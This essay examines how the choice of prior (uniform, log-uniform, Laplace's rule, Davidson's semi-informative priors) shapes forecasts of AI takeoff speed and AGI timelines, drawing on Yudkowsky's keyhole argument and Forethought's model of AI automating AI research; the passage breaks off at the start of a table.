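If Huemer is right that the principle of indifference should be applied to causes, a forecaster needs a model whose equations turn a few inputs into a duration. The forecaster spreads probability over the inputs, and the equations convert that into a prior for T. Researchers can measure some of the inputs, so this method uses some knowledge. But each input needs its own scale, so the forecaster must again choose between a uniform and a log-uniform prior, this time for every input.

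### The keyhole argument

In 2008 Yudkowsky made a version of this move without using any numbers. Let y be the ability of an AI system. If human researchers improve it at a constant rate m, then

dy/dt = m

and ability rises in a straight line. If the system does the research itself, the rate of improvement depends on how able it already is. In the simplest case,

dy/dt = m × y

which is exponential growth, like a bond whose owner reinvests the interest. A more general equation is

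dy/dt = m × yˢ

If s is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as ability rises. If s is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and y reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord (2026) describes this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* as a common way to model self-improvement, and adds that probably no one in the field expects a real system to reach infinity.

The wiki page *Narrow window argument against continuous takeoff* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that such a feedback loop should either peter out quickly or explode, though he did not commit to any particular equation. He thought a gradual takeoff unlikely because the diminishing returns would have to be exactly right for AI to pass through "the soft takeoff keyhole".

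In the same essay, Yudkowsky said that nobody could predict the course of self-improvement quantitatively, because it would be full of jumps, bottlenecks and insights. One reader objected that someone who can't make quantitative predictions can't say that takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months. Yudkowsky replied that these are different problems. Predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is harder than estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. He added that human time scales seem to cover a wide range only because we live in them, just as livable temperatures seem normal to us although most of the universe is much hotter or colder.

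The reply is right that we can know the size of a target without knowing the path of the arrow. But a small target is unlikely to be hit only if the possible paths are spread fairly evenly around it. Astronomers can work out that spread for an asteroid from the errors in their measurements and the law of gravity. Yudkowsky had no such source for self-improvement, so calling the target "narrow" presupposes some way of measuring the space of possibilities.

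Another reader asked why nobody simply estimated m, since it can take any value and none of them is special. Suppose that growth is exponential and that superintelligence needs a thousandfold improvement. It then takes 6.9/m months, so T lies between 1 and 120 months if m is between 0.058 and 6.9 per month. Whether that is a keyhole depends on the prior for m:

| Prior for m (per month) | Probability that T is between 1 month and 10 years |
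|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 10 | 68% |
| Uniform from 0 to 1,000 | 0.7% |
| Log-uniform from a millionth to a million | 17% |

A stricter version of the argument concerns s. Any smooth prior over s gives the exact value 1 a probability of zero, so steady exponential growth seems to require fine-tuning. Ord answers that this result depends mostly on the choice of equation. If ability instead grows at a rate proportional to y × log y, growth is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. He concedes that this is still a narrow exception. His stronger point concerns the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once, which he calls the generation time. If that time can't fall below some minimum, and each round multiplies ability by the same factor, growth settles into an exponential without fine-tuning.

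People might also hold growth near the knife edge. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that they might put up barriers when progress seems too fast and remove them when it seems too slow, as many governments did with COVID restrictions. A forecaster who takes either mechanism seriously shouldn't use a smooth prior over s.

Yudkowsky went further and said that history to date rules the keyhole out, apart from small loopholes. His evidence was the record of evolution and human progress, but he and Hanson disagreed about precedents, and the keyhole argument doesn't settle that disagreement. Without the historical evidence, the argument is only as good as the prior over the parameters.

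### A model of AI improving AI

Davidson and Houlden's 2025 forecasting model for Forethought has explicit priors of this kind. It begins when AI can fully automate AI research, which they define as a company being able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, computing hardware stays fixed. Better software amounts to more research labour, which produces better software, and so on.

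Forethought's earlier report, by Daniel Eth and Davidson, explains the loop with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two researchers take three months. If the doubling after that needs 18 papers, four researchers take four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and each later doubling is faster. Both cases have diminishing returns, since each doubling needs more papers than the last, but progress slows only if each doubling needs more than twice as many.

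The returns parameter r captures this. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles, and it is about 0.6 in the fizzling example and 1.7 in the accelerating one. The model's central equation is

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

If r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, doublings get shorter. The other parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of progress would double if the number of researchers suddenly doubled. In the toy example p is 1, because two researchers write twice as many papers as one. In reality researchers get in each other's way and compete for computing power, so the model uses a median of 0.3.

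Software can't improve forever, so the model lowers r by the same amount after each doubling until r reaches zero at a final limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit, and progress slows down from there.

Davidson and Houlden gave each input a range and spread probability evenly across it on some scale:

| Input | Range | Median | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|
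| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 | Log-uniform |
| Returns parameter r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Effect of extra researchers, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 11 | Uniform |

The last row also fits the pattern. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a uniform prior over orders of magnitude is a log-uniform prior over the size of the improvement. A uniform prior over the size itself would have put 90% of the probability on improvements of between 15 and 16 orders of magnitude.

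A computer then draws a value for each input, calculates the course of progress, and repeats this many times. In 57% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress at the recent rate fit into one year, and in 18% at least ten years do. Forethought rounds these figures to "about 60%" and "about 20%", and Davidson and Houlden ask readers to take at most one digit seriously. For comparison, three years separate GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, from the first version of ChatGPT. When Davidson and Houlden let the speed-up build gradually over five years before full automation, the 57% hardly changed, but the 18% rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to the more aggressive ranges they used in that version.

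### How wide the keyhole is

The model makes it possible to check Yudkowsky's claim on one set of assumptions. Suppose that superintelligence lies three years' worth of ordinary AI progress beyond full automation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and accounts for half of all progress, so with fixed hardware this takes 24 doublings. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 0.375 months. If we leave out the limit on software and write q for 2^(p × (1/r − 1)), the duration in months is

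T = 0.375 × (1 − q²⁴) ÷ (1 − q)

or simply 24 × 0.375 = 9 if r is exactly 1. With p at 0.3, this gives:

| r | T |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 152 years |
| 0.5 | 20 years |
| 0.6 | 5.6 years |
| 0.8 | 17 months |
| 1 | 9 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months |
| 3.6 | 2.6 months |

T does not change sharply as r passes 1, because 24 doublings are too few for the eventual difference between fizzling and exploding to show. T lies between one month and ten years for every r in the range that is above about 0.55. These values of r have 86% of the probability under a log-uniform prior for r, 95% under a uniform prior and 70% under a prior that is uniform in 1/r. On these assumptions, a takeoff on a human time scale is likely, even though exactly exponential growth has probability zero.

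Yudkowsky could fairly complain that the model assumes what he denies. It starts from the pace of human researchers, multiplies it by 8, and then lets it change smoothly. Even if r were infinite, so that improvements never got harder to find, each doubling would still take 81% as long as the one before, and T would be two months. Davidson and Houlden admit leaving out radical new approaches to AI, and also the possibility that the current approach stops working soon after full automation. But one of Yudkowsky's readers had already argued that a self-improving AI begins on the human time scale, because people will have built it and will for a while supply its parts. That seems a good reason to start the model from the pace of human researchers.

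### Three priors for r

A forecaster can use the model to work out T from r, but still has to decide how to spread probability over r. Each row of the next table uses the same range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, but a different scale. In the last column, the initial speed-up also varies, from 2 to 32, on the same scale as r, so the third row is uniform in 1/r and in 1 divided by the speed-up.

| Prior | Median r | r above 1 | T under a year, only r varies | T under a year, speed-up varies too |
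|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 1.2 | 58% | 63% | 59% |
| Uniform in r | 2.0 | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Uniform in 1/r | 0.7 | 33% | 38% | 25% |

The log-uniform figure in the last column is close to Forethought's 57%, which suggests that leaving out the limit and fixing p has little effect on the result here. Someone who accepts every equation and range in the model could still put the chance of a fast takeoff at 87% or 25% by using one of the other two priors. When we applied the same three kinds of prior directly to T, they gave 9%, 52% and 92%. Applying them to the causes of speed instead has therefore narrowed the disagreement, but not by much.

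There is some argument for each scale. The doubling-time equation contains 1/r rather than r, so a forecaster who wants to be indifferent over the quantity in the equation might choose the third row. But r is the number of software doublings we get from one doubling of research, and 1/r is the number of research doublings we need to double software once. These describe the same fact and neither is more natural, which is the problem Keynes found with volume and density. The log-uniform prior treats r and 1/r alike, which is a reason to prefer it to the other two but not evidence that r has a 58% probability of being above 1.

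Davidson and Houlden discuss a related objection in an appendix. In the underlying equations, r = p/β, where β measures how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Someone could argue that β and p are the fundamental quantities, so the model should draw values for them instead of for r and p. This is very nearly Huemer's rule. They reply, tentatively, that the best available evidence is about r itself, because researchers can compare the growth of software with the growth of research effort. If the data show that r is 2, a higher guess for p should raise the guess for β and leave r unchanged.

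I think that reply would be persuasive if the data fixed r closely, but they leave a ninefold range.

 

Even after we decide which quantities to treat as basic, we still have to choose a scale for them. Suppose p is as in the model and β is uniform between a third of its median value of 0.25 and three times that value. The chance that r is above 1 is then 36%. If β is log-uniform over the same range, the chance goes back to 58%.

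### What the evidence contributes

However, the range for r is based on a measurement and five adjustments. We can see how much each one matters by putting a log-uniform prior around every intermediate value, from a third of that value to three times it, as the model does with the final value.

| Step | Median r | r above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gains in training image-recognition systems | 1.4 | 65% |
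| More efficient training also buys more capable AI | 2.8 | 97% |
| Improvements after training, such as better prompting | 4 | 100% |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 | 100% |
| No new scales of hardware to find easy gains on | 1.7 | 74% |
| Fewer easy gains left by the time of full automation | 1.2 | 58% |

Only the first step directly measures research effort against results, while the others mix data with judgement. For example, the doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5.

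The adjustments matter as much as the scale does. If Davidson and Houlden had stopped at 4, the whole range would have been above 1, and all three priors would have implied that progress accelerates. The choice of scale matters because the evidence leaves r close to the threshold. The less a forecaster claims to know, the wider the range and the more the choice of scale matters. If the range ran from a tenth of 1.2 to ten times 1.2, the probability that r is above 1 would be 54% under the log-uniform prior, 93% under the uniform prior and 11% under the prior uniform in 1/r. Once we have settled on a logarithmic scale, it makes little difference whether the prior is flat or bell-shaped. A bell curve with 95% of its probability between 0.4 and 3.6 gives a 63% probability that r is above 1.

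Other estimates of r also fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's earlier report cites central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. It puts r at roughly 1 to 4 on recent trends, and at 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the central values of these estimates as 1.2 to 1.9, and calculates that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Ho and Whitfill stress that the uncertainty is very large, that their ranges straddle 1, and that their measures of both research effort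 and results are very imperfect.

It isn't clear what the results measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data, and that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few innovations that help more as computing power grows. If so, some of the past gains would not continue on fixed hardware, and r would be lower than the historical figures imply. Davidson and Houlden allow for something like this when they lower their estimate from 3 to 1.7. They based the size of that cut on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of performance, but every nine months on the measure they had started from.

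Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits the feedback into two parts. AI must become more efficient to run, so that there are more automated researchers, and it must learn to do a growing share of research tasks, so that the remaining human tasks don't limit progress. Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns on both are above 1. Tadepalli's best estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both exceed 1 in 49% of the simulated draws. He says this figure depends on input distributions chosen to span the published evidence and is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

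Tadepalli's results also show how a flat prior can shift an answer unnoticed. The median return on capability across the draws is 2.01, far below the best estimate of 3.45. Much of the drop comes from two inputs whose priors have medians below the preferred values, although no new data favoured lower figures. One input is how easily research tasks can substitute for each other. Its preferred value is 0.61, but its prior is uniform from 0 to 0.83, with a median of about 0.42. The other describes how research work divides between long and short tasks. Its preferred value is 1.31, but its log-uniform prior has a median of about 0.99.

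Two of Tadepalli's results, however, are fairly robust to such choices. Efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of draws, and learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. A model with flat priors may be more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating a probability.

### The limits of software

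Readers of the Forethought model objected most to its estimate of how much software could improve between the first fully automated research and the limits of software. Davidson and Houlden guess that training the first AI capable of such research would take about 10²⁸ calculations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Allowing for uncertainty, that leaves 2 to 6 orders of magnitude of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people. They estimate that surpassing people could add another 4 to 14, through improvements including more relevant data, better teaching material, freedom from the brain's physical constraints, and better coordination between copies. They cut the top of this second range to 10, partly to avoid counting the same gain twice, which gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

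One entry on the list was "fundamental improvements" to the brain's way of learning, worth a factor of 3 to 30. A critic asked why it was not 300, or 3 million, since the known laws of physics hardly constrain it. The critic also thought the paper looked far more rigorous than its evidence justified. Davidson agreed that this entry was especially ungrounded. He had interviewed people about how much room for improvement there was and asked others to review the guesses. He also accepted that the true uncertainty was wider than the model's range, but didn't think this was a flaw in the model, because great uncertainty about the limits makes the size of an intelligence explosion uncertain too. He argued that writing the assumptions down as numbers at least lets other people change them.

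A second reader doubted that the top of the range was extreme, because the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005. Davidson answered that transistors had started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas AI would start near the level of the brain. He also reran the model with the top of the range raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond human learning. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one year barely changed, but the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one rose by about ten percentage points, from around 15%.

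We should expect this, since three years of progress cover only a small part of the distance even in the original version. If superintelligence is about three years' progress beyond full automation, the guess about ultimate limits has little effect on T. The critic's complaint is fair, but it weakens claims about the extremes much more than the estimate of T. Davidson and Houlden conclude that, unless there is a major change in how AI works, progress over a year won't be 30 times as fast as it has been, because that would take about 30 orders of magnitude of improvement. Their range stops at 16, so no run of the model could have produced such a year, whatever scale they used within the range.

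### Ignorance about the equations

A forecaster who spreads probability over inputs may still be treating the equations as certain. The Forethought model assumes that research labour can substitute for computing power to a fixed degree (an elasticity of substitution of 1). In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu point out that if the two are closer to complements, so that extra researchers are of little use without extra computers, the feedback loop dies out when computing power for experiments runs short. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. They also note that training runs can take three months or more, and that there is no direct evidence of how much such delays would slow progress. A minimum time for each training run would set a minimum for Ord's generation time. Davidson and Houlden's results hardly changed when they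 assumed that some software gains go into making training faster, but that version of their model assumes that training can keep getting shorter.

The forecaster could assign probabilities to the equations as well, but equal weights would depend on how they divide the list, as with reference classes. Suppose, crudely, that three years of progress never happen within one year if labour and computing power are complements. The probability then falls from 57% to about 29% if complements count as one model, and to 19% if weak and strong complements count as two.

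## Treating past years as failed trials

A forecaster who trusts neither the equations nor the ranges can start from the simpler record of past failures. In 1956, researchers set out to build AI as capable as people, and each year in which they failed is some evidence that the task is hard. Laplace devised a rule that turns such a record into a probability by applying the principle of indifference to the unknown chance of success, rather than to dates or durations.

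### The rule of succession

Suppose that every trial of some kind has the same chance p of success, and that we don't know p. Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally probable. For any given p, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so by Bayes' rule our credence in each value of p after n failures is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The area under that curve is 1/(n + 1), which makes the new density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next trial succeeds is the average of p over this density:

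∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

The same calculation for s successes and f failures gives the rule of succession:

chance that the next trial succeeds = (s + 1) ÷ (s + f + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record, one success and one failure, and taking the fraction that succeeded. Without them, someone who had seen the sun rise three times would be certain that it would rise a fourth time.

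Laplace applied the rule to about 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Keynes mentions a German professor, Bobek, who used the same principles to calculate that the sun has no more than about a two-thirds chance of rising every day for the next 4,000 years. Both calculations leave out what astronomers know about why the sun rises.

### Sixty-four years without AGI

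In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Davidson, who later worked on Forethought's takeoff model, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that founded the field. Each year this person learned how much labour and computing power had gone into AI research and whether anyone had built AGI, but nothing else about what AI systems could do. Forecasters today have much more direct evidence than this person had, so Davidson's figures are now mainly of interest as a test of the method.

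If each year is a trial, 64 failures give a chance of 1/66 for the next year. The chance of 16 more failures, which would take us to the end of 2036, is

65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81 = 65/81 = 80%

so the probability of AGI by 2036 is 20%.

Davidson did not believe this number. Before the first trial, the rule gives success a probability of 1/2, so the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that fast. The early forecasts also depend on how long a trial lasts, and no length is obviously the right one:

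| Length of a trial | AGI in the first ten years | AGI by 2036, after 64 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 83% | 20% |
| One year | 91% | 20% |
| One month | 99% | 20% |

The middle column varies for the same reason that Keynes's example of volume and density gives conflicting answers. A uniform prior over the monthly chance of success is not uniform over the yearly chance. Under that prior, the monthly chance is as likely as not to exceed 1/2, so the yearly chance is as likely as not to exceed 99.97%.

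The last column hardly varies, because after many failures the forecast depends almost entirely on the ratio of the years ahead to the years behind. Even so, Davidson thinks the 20% is too high, because a forecast that starts out much too optimistic stays too optimistic. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet, but a sensible person in 1956 would have had doubts from the start.

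### The repaired rule

Davidson kept the idea of trials with a constant unknown chance and replaced the uniform prior with a more flexible one, a beta distribution. His version has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial, before any failures.
- The number of virtual successes controls how slowly failures lower that chance. Laplace's rule has one.
- The start date determines which failures count.
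- The trial definition says what one trial is.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success after n failures is

1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson chose v by asking which updates look reasonable. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/100 and sees 100 failures drops to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. He thought the drop to 1/1,100 was much too large and the drop to 1/110 much too small, and settled on values of v between 0.5 and 1.

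The first-trial probability matters most. In the table, v is 1, each trial is a year and the trials start in 1956.

| First-trial probability | AGI within the first 64 years | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 98% | 1/66 | 20% |
| 1/50 | 57% | 1/114 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 39% | 1/164 | 9% |
| 1/300 | 18% | 1/364 | 4% |
| 1/1,000 | 6% | 1/1,064 | 1.5% |

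This table gives little support to the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed for so long. Someone who started at 1/1,000 has barely changed their estimate, since they expected the 64 failures. Their forecast is low because they thought AGI was very hard to begin with.

Davidson chose the first-trial probability by looking at reference classes, and selecting these leaves much room for judgment. He listed 11 ambitious technologies or discoveries that scientific fields had pursued, with a median time to success of 75 years, and derived a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. Another reference class, unsolved mathematical conjectures, had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in a given year. He also argued that the probability should not be much above 1/100. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build perhaps ten technologies that could transform society,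 and if each had a first-trial probability much higher than that, we should expect an implausible number of them to arrive within a decade. He called all these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle.

The start date has a fairly small effect on the forecast if less promising years count for less. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, moving the start from 1956 to 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the forecast from 9% to 12%. Moving it back to 5000 BC, on the grounds that people already wanted to automate their work, lowers the forecast to 0.2% if every year counts equally. But a year in ancient Egypt was a much worse opportunity to build AGI than a year in the 1990s. If we weight each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, all of history before 1956 counts for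 only 140 to 220 modern years, and the forecast is 4% to 5%.

The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also considered defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research done so far, or as a 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system. Both were growing fast, so many trials would take place before 2036. His central forecast rose from 4% with calendar years to 8% with research and 15% with computing power.

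To combine these, he gave each definition a weight of 30%, left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights for how well each had predicted the failures up to 2020. Such adjustments can change the forecast substantially. For example, if first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 start with equal weight, their weights after 64 failures are about 7%, 36% and 56%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal. Davidson's final estimate was 8%, and the inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

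### How much indifference is left

Little of Laplace's indifference remains after the repair. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the prior for p is still nearly flat well below 1/300 but falls quickly above it. Weak evidence about past research now determines where the flat part ends, and the forecast depends mostly on that point. Davidson wrote that the project had made him trust priors less when they are justified by simplicity, symmetry or maximum entropy, and he recommended basing a prior on reference classes wherever possible.

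Something like indifference does remain in two other places. The first is Davidson's choice to count percentage increases in effort as trials. He was unsure even of the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would require, so he treated equal ratios of effort alike, much as the log-uniform prior does. He also tried counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial. With a growing field, that version would give the same probability of success in the next year after a thousand years of failure as it did before them, which he considered unreasonable.

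The second is the equal weights for the three trial definitions, which Davidson said he set by intuition. Like equal weights for reference classes, they depend on which options we list separately, but the effect is small here because the three forecasts are fairly close. Their average is 9%, or just under 8% if research and computing power count as one definition. By comparison, moving the first-trial probability from one end of Davidson's range to the other changes the calendar-year forecast by a factor of six.

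Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the report, describes the reference classes and the increases from the other trial definitions as the two most important parts of the framework. A forecaster who rejects Davidson's reference classes has only the formula left, and it works equally well with any first-trial probability.

### What the reviewers objected to

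Alan Hájek, whose work on reference classes bears on this problem, and Jeremy Strasser were among the academics who reviewed Davidson's report before he published it. They objected that AI research is not a series of independent trials with a constant chance of success. Each advance builds on earlier ones, so AGI was much less likely to arrive in 1957 than in 1970, but the model gives the first year the highest probability.

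Davidson agreed that the assumption was false but denied that it mattered much. He tried models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, in any order or in sequence. These models give very low probabilities in the early years. But if we keep the chance of success within the first hundred years the same, their probabilities come within a factor of two of the simple model's after a few decades.

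However, that agreement depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. In Davidson's example, which uses Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, a single achievement still missing after 64 years has a 20% chance of being completed by 2036. If three independent achievements are missing, the chance of completing them all by then is 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%. Anyone who knows something about what AI systems still can't do may therefore have good reason to depart from the model, since Davidson deliberately excluded such knowledge.

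Another reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure. A coin we know to be fair and a coin whose bias is completely unknown both get a probability of 1/2 for heads, although we know much more about the first coin. Averaging over several priors, as Davidson did, only partly answers this objection. Reviewers also proposed less favorable reference classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold.

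*Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (Hanson, 2020) begins by contrasting two kinds of mathematical paper. In the ideal kind, the opening pages make the assumptions clear, and a reader who trusts the authors not to make mistakes can skip the rest. In the other kind, the reader has to dig for key assumptions scattered through the paper. Scattered assumptions are a fair worry in a forecast with so many inputs, though Davidson did publish a summary table and a tool for changing the inputs.

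A harsher commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a forum copy of Epoch AI's summary, denied that a "first trial" was clear-cut enough to have a sensible probability. Davidson can reply that we could instead choose the chance of success within the first 20 or 50 years and work backwards, so it makes no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. That answers the complaint about trials, but we still need a basis for choosing the chance for the first 50 years.

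### Keynes's urn

Keynes's deeper objection was that the principle of indifference doesn't support the rule. Suppose an urn holds four balls, each black or white, and we know nothing about their colours. We could assign equal probability to the five possible proportions of black balls, from none to all four, or to the 16 possible arrangements of colours across the individual balls. Drawing a black ball makes further black balls more likely if the proportions are equally probable, but not if the arrangements are. The second assumption therefore creates the obstacle to learning that Myrvold pointed out.

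We can redo Davidson's calculation by treating 65 years as 65 balls, white for a success and black for a failure. Suppose first that every number of successes from 0 to 65 has the same probability, 1/66. After 64 failures, only two arrangements are possible. Either all 65 years are failures, which had a prior probability of 1/66, or only the last year is a success. A single success could fall in any of the 65 years, so the second arrangement had a prior probability of 1/66 × 1/65. The odds are therefore 65 to 1 against success in the last year, which is a probability of 1/66 and matches the rule.

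If all arrangements are instead equally probable, the same two remain and are equally likely, so the chance of AGI next year is 1/2.

Keynes thought that only the arrangements satisfy his repaired principle. In the urn of four balls, six arrangements are half black and only four are a quarter black, so our evidence about the two proportions is not symmetrical. If he is right, the principle of indifference does not justify Laplace's rule, and instead recommends a prior under which 64 years of failure provide no evidence about future years.

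He thought we could learn from experience, but that we cannot get from a count to a probability by mathematics alone, because we also need to know how much the cases resemble each other. He quoted with approval a 1703 letter to Jacob Bernoulli in which Leibniz wrote that such questions call for an accurate account of all the circumstances more than for subtle calculation.

A defender of Laplace can answer that if a fixed chance of success lies behind the trials, it explains the results, so by Huemer's rule we should be indifferent over the chance and not over the sequences it produces. Keynes accepted that Laplace's formula is correct for an urn with infinitely many balls if every composition is equally probable, but he objected that in most questions nothing corresponds to the urn. AI research is a good example, because a year with a few dozen researchers and a year with tens of thousands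 are not draws from the same urn. Davidson tries to make the draws alike by defining trials in terms of research and computing power.

Keynes also attacked the uniform prior for p directly. After a single failure, the rule gives any event a chance of 1/3, however strange the event. Four mutually exclusive events that had each failed to happen once would then have a total probability of 4/3. The statistician Karl Pearson had defended the uniform prior by claiming that, in our experience, proportions don't cluster around any particular value. Keynes replied that they obviously cluster near 0 and 1. Someone estimating the proportion of people who have red hair, or are called Jones, shouldn't think it as likely to be above a half as below. Keynes's objection, made a century before Davidson's work, is close to Davidson's reason for rejecting a first-trial probability of 1/2.

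Keynes also pointed out that the prior can't be uniform for every event's chance at once. Suppose AGI requires two independent breakthroughs in the same year, and we give the chance of each a uniform prior. The chance of getting both then averages 1/4, instead of the 1/2 that a uniform prior on AGI itself would give, and has an 85% probability of being below 1/2. The forecast for the first year therefore depends on whether we describe AGI as one achievement or two.

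### Elapsed time without trials

We can avoid choosing a length for the trials by letting them become shorter and shorter. If something has not happened in the Y years since we began to watch for it, Laplace's rule approaches a simple formula:

probability that it does not happen in the next t years = Y ÷ (Y + t)

For AGI, the probability of no arrival by 2036 is 64 ÷ (64 + 16), or 80%. Epoch AI's time-invariant version of Laplace's rule gives the same result for an event that has never happened. It assigns the uniform prior to the rate at which the event occurs, so dividing the years into months doesn't change the result. The choice of prior still matters, since Jeffreys's prior for p, equivalent to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure, gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 11% instead of 20%.

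The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached the same formula without assuming a constant chance. If nothing is special about when we observe something, we are as likely to be in the first tenth of its lifetime as in any other tenth. So there is a 50% chance that its remaining life is between one third and three times its past life, and also a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing Davidson's work, called Gott's argument a contemporary version of Laplace's.

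The same commenter pointed out that we could apply the reasoning to people instead of years. More people wonder when AGI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, a person picked at random from everyone who ever wonders has an even chance of living within one doubling time of AGI's arrival. At 11% a year, the growth rate Davidson used for AI researchers, the number doubles in less than seven years. Indifference over people therefore gives a median wait of under seven years, whereas indifference over years gave 64 years in 2020. To use Gott's argument, we have to choose whether to count years or people.

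Davidson distrusted the formula itself. If a new building has stood for a month, we shouldn't guess that it will stand for only one more, because we know that buildings usually last for decades. The reasoning works better for something that has already lasted much longer than we expected, because its age is then most of the evidence we have.

### A takeoff that has not begun

These rules all estimate how long an event will take to happen from how long we have already waited for it. The years without AGI are therefore evidence about when T begins, not how long it lasts. Until AI can fully automate AI research, T has not begun, so its elapsed part is zero. The formula then gives a probability of 0 ÷ (0 + t) = 0 that takeoff lasts longer than t, however small t is, which is plainly an artefact.

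Laplace's original rule does give an answer here, because its trials have a definite length, but the answer depends on that length. If each trial is a year, the probability of a fast takeoff is 50%. It rises to 80% with three-month trials, 92% with one-month trials, and 98% with one-week trials. The one-month figure matches the 92% from a uniform prior over speed because, on both priors, the chance that takeoff lasts more than t months is roughly 1/t.

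We could get a positive elapsed time by starting the clock earlier, say when AI first gave AI researchers noticeable help, but we would then be estimating the end of a longer period that includes the wait before T begins. Once T has begun, the formula is usable but not much help. Six months into takeoff, it would give even odds of superintelligence within another six months, but by then anyone who could observe the research would have far better evidence than the elapsed time.

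Davidson's repaired version can produce a prior for T, but our inputs largely determine the result. Suppose each month of takeoff is a trial, and we set one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/12. The median takeoff then lasts 11 months because we chose 1/12. The prior also assigns about 8% probability to takeoffs longer than ten years, which the assumed range for T rules out.

Davidson warned that his framework handles such end points badly. In his example, AGI needs at least 10²⁰ calculations, and we are 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. The framework then puts more than half the probability below 10²³, close to the bottom of the range. If we become 95% sure of the upper limit, more than half falls below 10²¹. For a quantity with a known minimum and maximum, he recommended a log-uniform prior, which for T again gives a 52% chance of a fast takeoff.

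## Updating the prior and checking how much it matters

A forecaster who sets a prior for T has to choose a scale, a range or a list of causes, and the principle of indifference does not determine that choice. The choice would matter little if evidence soon outweighed the prior. The forecaster can check this by updating several priors on the same evidence and seeing whether the conclusions still differ.

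### How much evidence would override the prior

The three scales gave probabilities of 9%, 52% and 92% for a takeoff of at most a year. Suppose some evidence is four times as likely if T is at most a year as if T is longer. The prior of 9% is odds of about 0.10 to 1. Multiplying by four gives 0.41 to 1, which is a probability of 29%. The table shows the same calculation for other priors and likelihood ratios.

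| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 9% | Starting from 52% | Starting from 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
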